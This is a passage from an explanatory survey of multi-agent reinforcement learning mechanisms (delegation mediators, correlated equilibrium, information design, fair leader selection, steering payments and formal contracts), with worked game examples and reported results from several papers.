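The same calculation works for $N$ agents and a multiplier of $n$. To deter a single free rider, the mediator must contribute for the other $N - 1$ agents with a probability of at most

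$$p = \frac{N(n-1)}{n(N-1)}.$$

This is 0.56 for ten agents with a multiplier of 2, and 0.83 for 25 agents with a multiplier of 5. Ivanov and colleagues also trained agents and mediators in these two games. The table gives the average reward over ten runs, scaled to be 0 when nobody contributes and 1 when everyone does.

| | 3 agents | 10 agents | 25 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mediator | 0.012 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
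| Naive mediator | 0.652 | 0.005 | 0.014 |
| Constrained mediator | 0.891 | 0.827 | 0.817 |

With three agents, the naive result is close to the 0.667 expected from two steady delegators and a free rider. Another equilibrium, in which each agent delegates at random with probability 2/3, would give only 0.59, so the agents seem to have settled into fixed roles.

The constrained mediator learned to contribute on behalf of a coalition of two with probability 0.774. Ivanov and colleagues find this precision surprising and attribute it to the agents' readiness to exploit any error the mediator makes, which pushes the mediator to correct it. At 0.774, free-riding still earns a slightly higher reward than joining (1.03 instead of 1), which may be one reason agents delegated 92% of the time rather than always.

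The naive mediator collapses in larger groups because agents do better by refusing to delegate, unless they can be fairly sure that the coalition would be too small without them. In both larger games, each contribution returns 0.2 to every agent, so contributing benefits a coalition only if it has at least six members. An agent that becomes the sixth member gains 0.2, whereas one that leaves a coalition with at least six others saves 0.8. As agents refuse, the coalition shrinks until it no longer contributes. By the end of training, agents delegated only 16% of the time in the group of ten and 12% in the group of 25, so the average coalition had two or three members.

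### Longer commitments

Delegating to the mediator must benefit an agent at every step if the commitment window is one step, but only on average if the window is longer. Ivanov and colleagues illustrate this with two rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In the first round, mutual cooperation gives the first agent −1 and the second 4. In the second round, it gives each of them 2, as usual. Mutual defection gives each agent 0 in both rounds.

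If agents decide whether to delegate separately in each round, the first agent refuses in the first round, and the two get a total of 4, all from the second round. If they decide once for both rounds, the first agent can expect $-1 + 2 = 1$, so it delegates, and the total rises to 7. In training, the first agent delegated in the first round 1% of the time with the one-round window and 99% with the two-round window. If the first agent's loss came in the second round instead of the first, it would want to leave halfway through, and the two-round window would prevent that.

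The longer window matters most in a repeated version of the public good game. Each agent starts with 1 unit of wealth. On each of ten turns, it can put half its current wealth into the common pool, and everything it earns carries over to the next turn. With three agents and a multiplier of 2, each agent's wealth grows by 50% per turn if everyone contributes, reaching $1.5^{10} \approx 57.7$. If nobody contributes, it stays at 1. The table gives the average scores Ivanov and colleagues report. The games with ten agents use a multiplier of 5.

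| | 3 agents, 1-step window | 3 agents, 10-step window | 10 agents, 1-step window | 10 agents, 10-step window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mediator | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Naive mediator | 0.145 | 0.963 | 0.0 | 0.788 |
| Constrained mediator | 0.478 | 0.986 | 0.729 | 0.787 |

With three agents, lengthening the window from one step to ten raises the constrained mediator's score from 0.478 to 0.986. The naive mediator improves more. With ten agents, the constraints make no difference once the window is long.

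This follows from the rules of the game. If two agents delegate on all ten turns and the third never does, the free rider ends with 15.7 and the other two with 4.7 each. An agent that has to choose once for the whole game would get 57.7 by delegating, so the mediator no longer needs to deter free-riding.

The final wealth in that case is 25 out of a possible 173, or 0.145, which is the naive mediator's score with the short window. One agent therefore seems to have refused on every turn. But always refusing is not a best response, even when agents can decide each turn. An agent that refuses once saves a sixth of its wealth. The other two each end the turn poorer by a third of that agent's wealth, so they contribute less on the next turn, and the agent loses two-ninths of its earlier wealth. Refusing therefore benefits an agent only on the last turn. An agent that delegated nine times and then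 refused would end with 64, about four times as much as one that always refused. This contradicts Ivanov and colleagues' claim that any behaviour that emerges from their method is "by design an equilibrium".

They suggest that the constrained mediator did poorly with the short window because each weight is a single number, or because short windows are inherently limited. A problem in how the agents learn seems at least as likely. Each agent observes only its own wealth and the turn number, so its critic has no information about whether the others have become richer or poorer. After a refusal, the agent observes the immediate saving but cannot connect the later loss to the refusal. Agents in the Externality Mushrooms experiment made a similar mistake. With a ten-step window, the algorithm credits the decision to delegate with everything the agent earns over ten turns. The longer window therefore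 changes what agents learn from as well as what they agree to. Training agents on ten-turn returns while letting them decide every turn would separate the two effects.

The ten runs behind the average of 0.478 may also have had very different outcomes. For example, if four reached full cooperation and six ended with a permanent free rider, the average would be 0.49.

### Simple games and central information

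Ivanov and colleagues chose games whose best outcome they already knew, so that the only difficulty was getting agents to accept it. They ran no competing methods as baselines. They considered a comparison with an algorithm that maximises total reward uninformative, because it would easily find the best outcome in these games. They also ruled out Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, in which an agent takes into account how its opponent will learn, because it works only with two agents and requires the transition function. The results show that the constraints improve on a naive mediator, but not how a trained mediator compares with payments or other remedies.

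Training also requires central access to information, because the critic needs the observations and rewards of all agents, including those that refuse to delegate. After training, the mediator needs only the coalition members' observations, but it still has to carry out their actions itself so that no agent can pretend to delegate and then defect. A company that trains its own fleet can meet these conditions. Agents with different owners might conceal their rewards or report false ones, and the method does not protect against this.

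*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) more realistically assumes that agents can see what happens to others but not their rewards. Each agent uses its own rewards to infer how well the others are doing. A mediator's critic could perhaps use similar estimates when the agents are rewarded for the same things. In the thermostat example, these estimates would be badly wrong because agent 1 would infer that agent 2 is also rewarded for a warm room.

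The constraints also cover only one agent's decision at a time. Ivanov and colleagues leave refusals by groups to future work, because the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of agents.

### Later tests

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* is the most direct follow-up, and it uses the released mediator code as a baseline for a rival method. In this method, each agent proposes its own next action, sees the other proposals and decides whether to accept the whole plan. The proposals become binding only if every agent accepts, and otherwise all agents act freely, so none can free-ride on the others' agreement. In a public good game with up to ten agents, the agents accepted more than 99% of the plans.

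In a prisoner's dilemma, the naive mediator came second to this method, while the constrained mediator did not settle on either cooperation or defection. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* attributes the constrained mediator's failure to settle to inaccurate value estimates and changing weights that keep shifting its objective. This result doesn't contradict Ivanov and colleagues, who tested only the naive mediator in the basic prisoner's dilemma. The naive mediator already satisfies both constraints there, so adding them brings no benefit and can make training less stable.

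Neither mediator led to cooperation in a second game, where two agents start at opposite ends of a line. On every turn, for each position an agent has advanced toward the other's end, it gains 1 and the other loses 2. The developers of a competing method made these comparisons and designed the second game. No independent replications of the public good results have been found so far.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used no reinforcement learning in *CoopEval*. They had six language models from 2024 and 2025 play four one-round games, including a prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public good game. Each player proposed a mediator, and the players voted on the proposals. Each player then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator, knowing its full plan. On a scale where 0 is universal defection and 1 is full cooperation, the average payoff rose from 0.072 without a mediator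 to 0.695 with one. Results by model ranged from 0.24 for GPT-4o to about 0.86 for three of the newer models. In a simulated population that shifted toward the most successful models, the average reached 1.

Their public good game is an easier test of free-riding because its multiplier is only 1.5. A coalition of two gains nothing by contributing, so the mediator can withhold its members' contributions when another player free-rides without lowering their payoffs. In the game with a multiplier of 2, carrying out the same threat lowers the members' payoffs.

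None of these follow-ups tests agents that make lasting changes to a shared environment. The games in *CoopEval* last one round, and the agents on the line change only their own positions. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* also trains a mediator, but that mediator picks leaders and aims for fairness. The closest test is still the 2021 Clean Up experiment by McAleer and colleagues, but its mediator finished learning before the agents began.

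Commons Harvest would be a harder test for a mediator that learns alongside the agents. An agent could refuse to delegate until it had stripped a patch of apples, then join the coalition and share what the others had preserved. The encouragement constraint covers this case in principle, because the values it compares include future rewards. But the critic would have to estimate those values for many states of the orchard and, with seven agents, for 127 possible coalitions.

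## Mediators that recommend, inform or set the order of play

Delegation requires agents to give up control of their actions. Weaker mediators let agents choose their own actions but influence those choices by recommending actions, revealing information or deciding who moves first. An agent risks less by listening to such a mediator than by delegating its actions, but the mediator cannot punish an agent by acting on behalf of the others.

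### Correlated equilibrium

*Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, by Madmon and Tennenholtz, describes two companies that must choose a communication format for their negotiating agents. The first prefers free-form language and the second prefers structured messages, but both lose if the formats differ.

| | Second company: language | Second company: structured |
|---|---|---|
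| First company: language | 5, 3 | −2, −2 |
| First company: structured | −2, −2 | 3, 5 |

Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria with a total payoff of 8, but each favours one company. In a third equilibrium, the companies randomise independently. The first chooses language with probability 7/12 and the second with probability 5/12, so their choices differ 51% of the time. Each company has an expected payoff of 11/12, for a total of 11/6.

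A mediator can flip a fair coin and recommend language to both companies on heads and structured messages on tails. If one company follows the recommendation, the other gets 5 or 3 by following it and −2 by deviating. Each company's expected payoff is therefore 4, for a total of 8. This is the same total as in the matching equilibria, but with equal expected payoffs. After any single flip, one company still gets 5 and the other 3.

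The coin is an example of a correlated equilibrium, which Aumann proposed in 1974. A mediator draws a joint action $a$ from a publicly known distribution $p$ and privately recommends to each agent its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent gains by deviating from any recommendation while the others follow theirs:

$$\sum_{a_{-i}} p(a_i, a_{-i})\left[u_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i', a_{-i})\right] \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } i,\ a_i,\ a_i'.$$

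These are called obedience constraints. For example, when the first company is advised to use language, it does so only if $7\,p(\text{language, language}) \ge 5\,p(\text{language, structured})$. The coin satisfies this constraint because its recommendations always match.

The constraints are linear in the probabilities, and so is expected welfare. A linear program can therefore find the best correlated equilibrium:

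$$\max_{p} \sum_a p(a) \sum_i u_i(a) \quad \text{subject to the obedience constraints},\quad p(a) \ge 0,\quad \sum_a p(a) = 1.$$

Every Nash equilibrium satisfies these constraints if each player's recommendation is drawn independently, so the best correlated equilibrium is at least as good as the best Nash equilibrium. Madmon and Tennenholtz call the ratio between the two the value of correlation. This ratio is 1 in the format game.

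The ratio can exceed 1 if recommendations are private. In the game of chicken described earlier, two agents get 4 each if both yield and 0 each if neither does, while a lone yielder gets 1 and the other gets 5. The best Nash equilibrium has a total of 6. Suppose the mediator picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: both yield, only agent 1 yields, or only agent 2 yields. When an agent is told to yield, the other yields with probability 1/2, so the agent's expected payoff is 2.5 whether it yields or not, and it has no reason to deviate. The average total is 20/3, or about 6.7, and the value of correlation is 1.11. If the recommendations were public, an agent would not yield when both were told to, because it could get 5 instead of 4.

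A mediator that acts for delegators can reach a total of 8 in the same game. It yields for both agents if both delegate. If only one delegates, the mediator does not yield, and the other agent gets at most 1.

Recommendations achieve nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, where defection is always the best response. The same is true in the thermostat example, where each agent agrees to push one unit harder only if the recommendation implies that the other is pushing, on average, 1.5 units harder in the opposite direction. The recommendations to each agent would therefore have to vary at least 1.5 times as much as those to the other, which is possible only if neither set varies at all. The only correlated equilibrium is the old one, with payoffs of −3 each.

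### Choosing what to reveal

A mediator that knows more than the agents can also influence them through what it reveals. In information design, the mediator commits to a signalling scheme, a rule that gives the probability of each message in each state. It then observes the state and sends a message, and the agents update their beliefs and act. The obedience constraints are the same as before, except that agents also average over the states they cannot observe.

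Suppose the environment in the prisoner's dilemma is fragile a quarter of the time, and only the mediator knows when. In a fragile environment, a defector later loses an extra 12, so defecting leaves it 7 worse off overall instead of 5 better off.

| Mediator's rule | When the agents cooperate | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal nothing | Never | −6 |
| Reveal the state | When the environment is fragile | 1 |
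| Recommend cooperation whenever the environment is fragile, and 7/15 of the time when it is not | Whenever the mediator recommends it | 2.4 |

Under the third rule, a recommendation to cooperate means the environment is fragile with probability 5/12. The expected gain from defecting is then 0, so the agents have no reason to disobey. Both are better off than if they always knew the state.

The mediator cannot recommend cooperation more often than this, because the agents know its rule. As *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) explains, the beliefs that different messages produce must average to the agents' original belief. Here, the agents believe the environment is fragile with probability 5/12 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest, which averages to the original 1/4.

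A party that knows more than the others may also use that knowledge for its own benefit. Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) use the standard example of a professor who writes recommendation letters in *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. A third of the students are strong. The company gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one, and the professor gains 1 from every hire. Without letters, the company hires nobody and both get 0. With honest letters, each gets an average of 1/3 per student. But the professor does best by recommending all the strong students and just under half of the weak ones. A recommended student is then slightly more likely to be strong than weak, so the company still hires. The professor's average payoff is nearly 2/3, and the company's is just above 0.

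The professor's and company's rewards add up to 2/3 whether the letters are honest or misleading, because hiring a weak student only moves 1 from the company to the professor. If the company instead lost 2 for each weak student it hired, the professor could recommend only a quarter of the weak students, and the total would drop to 1/2. Lin and colleagues warn that persuasion may not serve social welfare. They note that a sender can pursue welfare if its reward is the sum of both parties' rewards.

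A platform's own goals can also lead it to withhold information that every agent wants. In another of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples, $N$ developers each choose a setting for an AI agent, such as how exploratory it should be. Each wants to match the user's preference $\theta$, a random number with mean 0 and variance 1 that only the platform knows, and loses half the squared error. The platform wants the settings to reflect $\theta$ on average but also to differ from each other. It recommends

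$$a_i = \left(\frac{1}{2\rho} + \frac{1}{2N}\right)\theta + \text{noise}_i,$$

where $\rho$ measures how much it values diversity and the noise is negatively correlated across developers. With ten developers and $\rho = 1$, the optimal recommendations leave each developer with an average loss of 0.225. That is better than the 0.5 each would lose without any information, but the loss would be 0 if the platform revealed $\theta$. The diversity may benefit users, whose payoffs the developers' total leaves out.

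### Learning to send and use signals

Lin and colleagues extend the letter example to a Markov signaling game, in which a sender observes the state and sends a message at every step, and a receiver acts on the message and its own observation. Both use reinforcement learning. Early in training, the messages are mostly random, so the receiver learns to ignore them. The sender then gains nothing by making them informative, so the two can get stuck in an equilibrium where messages carry no information.

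The proposed remedy has two parts. The first changes how the sender learns. An ordinary policy-gradient method makes a message more likely if good results followed it. The signaling gradient also traces how a change in the message would alter the receiver's action:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[W^{\text{sender}}(s,a)\left(\nabla \log \varphi(\sigma \mid s,o) + \nabla \log \pi(a \mid o,\sigma)\right)\right].$$

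Here $\varphi$ is the signalling scheme, $\pi$ the receiver's policy, $\sigma$ the message, $o$ the receiver's observation, and $W$ the long-run value of action $a$ in state $s$. The gradients are with respect to the sender's parameters.

The second part is a looser version of the obedience constraints. Messages no longer have to name an action. Instead, the receiver must do at least as well by responding to the message it got as by responding as if it had got any other message $\sigma'$:

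$$\sum_s d(s)\,\varphi(\sigma \mid s,o) \sum_a \left[\pi(a \mid o,\sigma) - \pi(a \mid o,\sigma')\right] W^{\text{receiver}}(s,a) \ge 0,$$

where $d(s)$ is how often state $s$ occurs. Lagrange multipliers penalise violations, as in Ivanov and colleagues' mediator. But these multipliers stay fixed during training, which worked better in Lin and colleagues' tests than adjusting them.

In the letter game, senders trained with the constraints learned the scheme that is best for the professor. Without the constraints, they ended up writing letters that the company ignored. DIAL, an older method for cooperative agents, led to honest letters. In a second game, the sender wants the receiver to reach a red apple, but the receiver wants a green one and sees only its own position. The signaling gradient was essential in this game too. The sender earned less when the receiver could see more for itself.

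In the hiring example, a patient receiver (the company) could also refuse to hire anyone until the professor's letters become more honest. To discourage this, Lin and colleagues' method can require that obeying a message benefit the receiver by at least some margin. Larger margins made the letters more honest. The method gives the sender access to the receiver's policy during training, which the receiver's owner might not allow if someone else owns the sender. The experiments cover only one sender and one receiver. An earlier theoretical work, *Informational Design of Dynamic Multi-Agent System* (2021), considers several agents in a game that unfolds over time, and points out that an adversary could use the same tools to manipulate agents through disinformation.

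*Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) repeated the letter experiment with simpler learners. The professor committed to a scheme for 50 letters at a time, and the company could see the scheme. After 200,000 letters per trial, the average rewards over 100 trials were 0.54 for the professor and 0.06 for the company. Honest recommendations would have given each of them 1/3. The professor settled on two schemes. One recommended every strong student and 45% of weak ones. The other recommended no strong students and 55% of weak ones, so students without a recommendation were more likely to be strong.

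They also derive how honest a sender has to be. Suppose it gives the advice that is best for the receiver with probability $p$, and otherwise the advice that is best for itself. If these two kinds of advice are worth $V_{RR}$ and $V_{RS}$ to the receiver, and acting alone is worth $U_R^0$, the receiver listens only if

$$p \ge \frac{U_R^0 - V_{RS}}{V_{RR} - V_{RS}}.$$

In the letter game, the values are 1/3, −1/3 and 0, so $p$ must be at least 1/2. A receiver with better information of its own can demand more honesty. When the sender could also charge for its advice, it took much of the receiver's remaining payoff.

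Other recent work relaxes the assumption that the receiver knows and trusts the scheme. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) argues that long-term interaction can replace a formal commitment, since both sides come to know each other's strategies. In *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), the receiver has to learn the scheme over repeated rounds, so the sender must balance hiding information against making the scheme easy to work out. *Information Bargaining* (2025) lets the receiver commit as well, by announcing that it will follow advice only if the sender's scheme is at least as good for the receiver as one the receiver names. In the letter game, a company that made this commitment credibly could insist on honest letters, because the professor prefers a payoff of 1/3 to nothing.

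*Learning to Design Information* (2026) studies a sender that can only estimate the receiver's beliefs. Small errors in that estimate can change the receiver's decision. If the professor recommends half the weak students, but the company believes that only 30% of students are strong rather than a third, the company calculates a 46% chance that a recommended student is strong and hires nobody. The proposed scheme sometimes reveals the state completely, which gives the receiver a stronger reason to follow the remaining recommendations.

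### Choosing who moves first

In the format game, a company that announces its choice first gets its preferred outcome, because the other does best by matching it. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one agent leads and the others respond. If the same company always leads, it gets 5 every round and the other gets 3. If they take turns leading, each averages 4, as with the fair coin.

In *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Dodwadmath and Maghsudi train a mediator to pick the leader in each state so as to maximise the return of the worst-off agent rather than the sum of returns. The mediator is meant to make leaders behave fairly as well as to share out the leadership. In the study's version of chicken, the leader can go straight, which gives it 7 and the follower 2; brake, which gives both 6; or swerve, which gives the leader 2 and the follower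 7. An episode lasts four steps.

| Behaviour over four steps | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 always leads and goes straight | 28 | 8 | 36 |
| Agents alternate as leader and go straight | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| The leader always brakes | 24 | 24 | 48 |

Alternation removes the inequality but leaves a third more welfare unclaimed. A leader therefore needs a reason to brake.

The algorithm, called JAM-QL, uses Q-learning for both the agents and the mediator. An agent learns only from the steps on which it leads. If it next leads $k$ steps later, the value of its action is

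$$Q_i(s_t, a_i) = \sum_{m=0}^{k-1} \gamma^m r_i^{t+m} + \gamma^k \max_{a_i'} Q_i(s_{t+k}, a_i').$$

An agent that loses the leadership for a while therefore sees the cost in the rewards it collects as a follower. The mediator estimates a separate return for every agent under each possible leader. Its rule has three parts:

1. It picks the leader for which the lowest of these returns is highest.
2. It adds each agent's past rewards to the estimates. An agent that has taken more than its share is then less likely to lead again.
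3. After the last step, it can transfer reward between agents, but need not do so if the leader acted fairly.

The agents update their policies in turn, followed by the mediator. Updating all of them at once usually led to similar results.

A simpler mediator shows why the third part matters. It let agent 1 lead as long as agent 1's accumulated reward was no higher than agent 2's. Agent 1 learned to brake on the first three steps and go straight on the last, when it could no longer lose the lead. Agent 1 then earns 25 and agent 2 earns 20. With the possible transfer at the end, agent 1 braked on every step. Braking earns the leader only 1 less than going straight, so the threat of losing slightly more than 1 is enough to make it brake.

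Dodwadmath and Maghsudi prove that the agents' policies converge to a Markov perfect equilibrium with the fairest possible returns, under several assumptions:

- The agents and the mediator know all transition probabilities and rewards.
- Leading is better for an agent's expected return than following at every stage, even if it sometimes means a lower immediate reward.
- In each state, every agent has exactly one action that maximises its chance of leading again.
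- Followers respond in a fixed way that maximises their immediate reward, and everyone knows these responses.

The proof shows that each update can only raise the mediator's value. An agent has an incentive to lead again, and the mediator rewards fairness with leadership, so the agent moves toward fairer actions. The third assumption rules out an agent switching back to a less fair action that keeps it in the lead just as often. This assumption cannot hold on the last step of an episode, where no action affects who leads next, so the threatened transfer has to provide the incentive for fairness on that step.

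In experiments, JAM-QL reached the fairest outcome in chicken with two and with four agents, and came close in a prisoner's dilemma. This prisoner's dilemma is easier than the usual one because a follower cannot exploit a cooperative leader. If the leader cooperates, the follower automatically cooperates too, and the leader gets 2 and the follower gets 1. If the leader defects, the leader gets 3 and the follower gets −2. Over four steps, two agents who take turns leading get 6 each if they always cooperate and 2 each if they always defect.

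Another experiment used a grid world in which the leader chooses what to collect. One kind of resource gives the leader 5 and the follower 1, and another gives both 4. When some agents had no selfish option, picking them as leaders was enough to get fair choices in the two-agent version. When every agent had one, only the full algorithm consistently led to fair choices. Letting agents vote for a leader gave erratic results in the matrix games because the agents often failed to agree. All results are averages of only five training runs. The agents cannot decline the mediator's choice of leader or the final transfer.

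### Choosing which language model to deploy

Before agents built on language models meet, their owners choose each agent's model, instructions and tools. Madmon and Tennenholtz call this the agent design game and argue that mediators should intervene at this stage. Each owner's payoff depends on every owner's choice of agent, so ordinary game theory applies.

In one invented example, two owners choose between a strong and a cheap model for contract bargaining, and the second owner can add a tool that looks up market prices. In the only equilibrium, both choose the cheap model and the second owner adds the tool, which gives each a payoff of 3.90. Two strong models without the tool would give them 3.91 and 4.23. If the platform forbids the tool, both still choose the cheap model, but their total payoff rises from 7.80 to 8.47. The ban is not a Pareto improvement, because the second owner's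 payoff falls from 3.90 to 3.85.

Their second case uses data from GLEE, a benchmark in which language models play economic games. Alice and Bob each choose one of 13 models to bargain for them. The two agents alternate offers, and Alice's agent makes the first. For each pair of models, the payoffs are averages over dozens of bargaining settings. Without a mediator, in the only Nash equilibrium, Alice chooses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Bob chooses Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

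| | Total payoff | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No mediator | 0.073 | |
| Only selected Gemini models allowed | 0.082 | +11.3% |
| Recommendations with vouchers | 0.095 | +29.6% |

The restricted menu works only if it leaves out Gemini 1.5 Flash. If that model is available, there is a second equilibrium that is worse than having no mediator. A platform that simply limited its users to one company's models could therefore lower welfare.

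The second mediator recommends a pair of models and offers vouchers, such as computing credits, if both owners follow the recommendation. It uses the linear program for correlated equilibrium, with expected payments added to the obedience constraints and subtracted from the objective. The solution recommends only five of the 169 possible pairs, one of them 65% of the time. The vouchers cost 0.0073 on average, about 10% of the original total. After subtracting this cost, the improvement is about 20%. The platform has to pay out these vouchers, unlike the promised payments that Madmon and Tennenholtz use to settle the format game, which never fall due.

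These gains are calculated, since no owners faced the menu or the vouchers. The payoffs are also averages over past interactions between models that have since been superseded. A platform would need such data for current models to design either intervention, and errors in estimating the payoffs could change which pair is an equilibrium. The percentages look large partly because the original total is close to zero. The absolute gains are 0.008 and 0.022.

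Madmon and Tennenholtz discuss two objections to mediation. The first is that markets may correct themselves, while intervention can stifle innovation, reduce diversity or provoke new strategic behaviour. They accept that some interactions need no mediator and call for methods to identify those that do. The second is that mediation can benefit some parties at the expense of others, including those outside the game. For instance, a Gemini-only menu excludes every other developer, whose losses do not appear in Alice and Bob's total. They suggest including such outsiders as players, and either requiring that nobody loses or penalising large individual losses. Both options could rule out the intervention with the highest total.

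## Payments and contracts

Recommendations cannot stop the thermostat agents from pushing against each other, but payments can. Suppose an outside party, the payer, checks the temperature after each round. It pays each agent 1 minus the squared distance between the temperature and the other agent's target:

$$p_1 = 1 - (x+1)^2, \qquad p_2 = 1 - (x-1)^2.$$

A negative amount is a charge. If the room is half a degree too warm, for example, agent 1 pays 1.25 and agent 2 receives 0.75. With these payments, agent $i$'s total payoff becomes

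$$u_i + p_i = -1 - 2x^2 - 0.5\,a_i^2.$$

Agent $i$'s best response is now $a_i = -4x$. Adding the two agents' equations gives $x = -8x$, so the temperature is 0 and neither agent pushes. This is the only equilibrium, and each agent gets −1 instead of −3.

Both payments are $1 - 1 = 0$ in this equilibrium. At any other temperature $x$, they add up to $-2x^2$, so the payer takes in money and never runs a deficit. If the agents start from their old pushes of 2 and −2 and best-respond simultaneously, each push shrinks by a fifth per round. The room stays at 0, so no money changes hands while they learn.

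### Charging agents for their effect on others

These are Groves payments. Each agent's payment rises and falls with the other agents' payoffs, so anything that raises social welfare also raises the agent's own total payoff. The formula leaves out the other agent's effort cost because an agent cannot change that cost through its own push.

Groves payments also help when the payer does not know what the agents want. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) mentions the best-known version, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which makes it optimal for agents to report their preferences truthfully. Suppose agent 2 claims that its target is −2 instead of −1. The payer then charges agent 1 more for warmth, and agent 1 starts to cool the room. But agent 2's payment depends on agent 1's target, so agent 2 must pay for the cold and heats the room to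 limit the charge. Its payoff falls from −1 to about −1.5.

The guarantee against a deficit is less general, and holds here because the two targets are equally far from the temperature of an untouched room. If agent 2's target were 0, the same rule would still maximize social welfare, but the payer would lose about 1.49 per round. The payer could recover this loss with a fixed entry fee, as long as the agents still wanted to take part.

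### Promises that cost nothing

In 2004, Monderer and Tennenholtz studied a payer that cannot charge agents, a problem they called k-implementation. The payer promises non-negative payments that make a chosen action at least as good as any other for each agent, whatever the other agents do. The amount it has to pay when they all comply is $k$.

In the stag hunt, an agent gets 4 for hunting the stag with the other agent, 1 for hunting it alone, and 3 for hunting a hare. If a payer promises 2 to any agent that hunts the stag alone, that agent gets 3 in total, so hunting the stag is never worse than hunting a hare. The payer owes nothing if both agents hunt the stag. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) explains that only Nash equilibria can be reached for free in this way. In any other outcome, at least one agent gains by deviating, and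 the payer must match that gain.

Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is not an equilibrium, so sustaining it costs the payer 5 per agent, and the total of 10 exceeds the welfare gain of 4. The money isn't wasted, since the agents receive it, but the payer needs both the money and a reason to spend it. In the thermostat example, an agent gains 2/3 by pushing while the other does nothing, so preventing both from pushing costs at least 4/3. Groves payments avoid this cost because an agent that pushes can be charged.

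### Steering agents that learn

Agents that are still learning may not recognise the best action at once. Zhang and colleagues assume only that the agents are no-regret learners, meaning that each agent's average regret per round tends to zero. An agent's regret is the most it could have earned by using one fixed strategy in every round, minus what it actually earned.

Zhang and colleagues scale all payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 and pick a target equilibrium without randomisation. In a one-move game that the agents repeat many times, the payer gives agent $i$

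$$p_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if agent } i \text{ does not play its target action,} \\ \alpha & \text{if every agent plays its target action,} \\ 1 + \alpha & \text{if agent } i \text{ does but another agent does not.} \end{cases}$$

The 1 in the payment covers any loss to an agent from others deviating. The small bonus $\alpha$ makes the target action better than any other by at least $\alpha$. A learner with average regret $r$ therefore plays other actions in at most a fraction $r/\alpha$ of rounds.

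A larger bonus reduces deviations but costs more. With $n$ agents, $T$ rounds and a regret of at most $R(T)$ per agent, Zhang and colleagues balance the two by setting $\alpha = \sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon = 4nR(T)/T$. They prove that the average payment to each agent and the distance between actual play and the target are then both at most $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. For common learning algorithms, regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, so this bound shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$, and cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds.

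Total payments still grow without limit, and Zhang and colleagues show that no fixed budget works in general. Once the budget runs out, learners can return to the worse outcome and still have low regret, because that outcome is also an equilibrium.

Steering is harder in games with several moves if the payer sees only the moves that agents actually make. To persuade one agent to hunt the stag while the others hunt hares, the payer may have to reward it in a situation that seldom arises, so the reward has to be large. Zhang and colleagues construct, for any fixed limit on single payments, a game in which steering fails. Steering becomes possible if the limit can grow with the number of rounds $T$, although the bound then shrinks only like $T^{-1/8}$.

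This method leads agents to equilibria that the game already has, so it suits the stag hunt but not the thermostat example. A payer who also recommends actions can steer agents to correlated equilibria, but in the thermostat example the only correlated equilibrium is the original equilibrium. The theory also assumes that every round restarts the same game, so it covers changes to the environment within a round but not damage that carries over into the next.

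### Why gifts fail

Agents could also pay each other through gifting, which lets an agent give part of its reward to another agent at every step. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose agent 1 defects and gives agent 2 a gift of 6 for cooperating. Both would end up with 1, which is better than the 0 they get from mutual defection. But once agent 2 has cooperated, the gift only lowers agent 1's payoff, so agent 2 has no reason to count on it.

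*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) cites a proof that gifting cannot change a game's Nash equilibria. If the agents meet repeatedly, one could reward the other so that it keeps helping, but this relies on patience and memory, like the threats of punishment described earlier.

Commitments to act are limited because an agent agrees to one only if it expects to be better off under its original reward. In Clean Up, no agent would commit to cleaning the river while the others pick apples, because cleaning earns no reward.

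### Formal contracts

Christoffersen and colleagues let agents agree on binding transfers of reward before play begins. One agent proposes a contract $\theta$, which specifies a transfer $\theta_i(s,a)$ to each agent $i$ for every state and joint action. The transfers always add up to zero. If every agent accepts, the contract changes their rewards from $r_i(s,a)$ to

$$r_i(s,a) + \theta_i(s,a).$$

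If any agent refuses, they play the original game. The agents choose their own actions either way.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the contract could require a defector to pay 6 to a cooperator. If only one agent defects, each gets 1 after the payment. Cooperation earns 2 instead of 1 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so both agents cooperate. They accept the contract because it raises each agent's payoff from 0 to 2.

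A contract between the agents can also replace the outside payer in the thermostat example. Suppose agent 1 pays agent 2 $2x$, which means agent 2 pays agent 1 when the room is too cold and $x$ is negative. Each agent's payoff becomes $-1 - x^2 - 0.5\,a_i^2$, and the only equilibrium is again for neither to push. The transfer is 0 there, and at every temperature one agent receives exactly what the other pays.

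Christoffersen and colleagues prove that every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts has the highest possible social welfare. In their definition, this is the same as a Markov perfect equilibrium. The theorem requires that:

- All agents observe the full state of the game.
- A single agent makes one take-it-or-leave-it proposal.
- The proposer can choose any transfer rule with payments up to $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward possible in one step.
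- Transfers happen automatically, so no agent can break the contract.

In general, the contract has to depend on everyone's actions. But if the next state always reveals who deviated, the contract can depend on the states alone, which makes the set of possible contracts much smaller.

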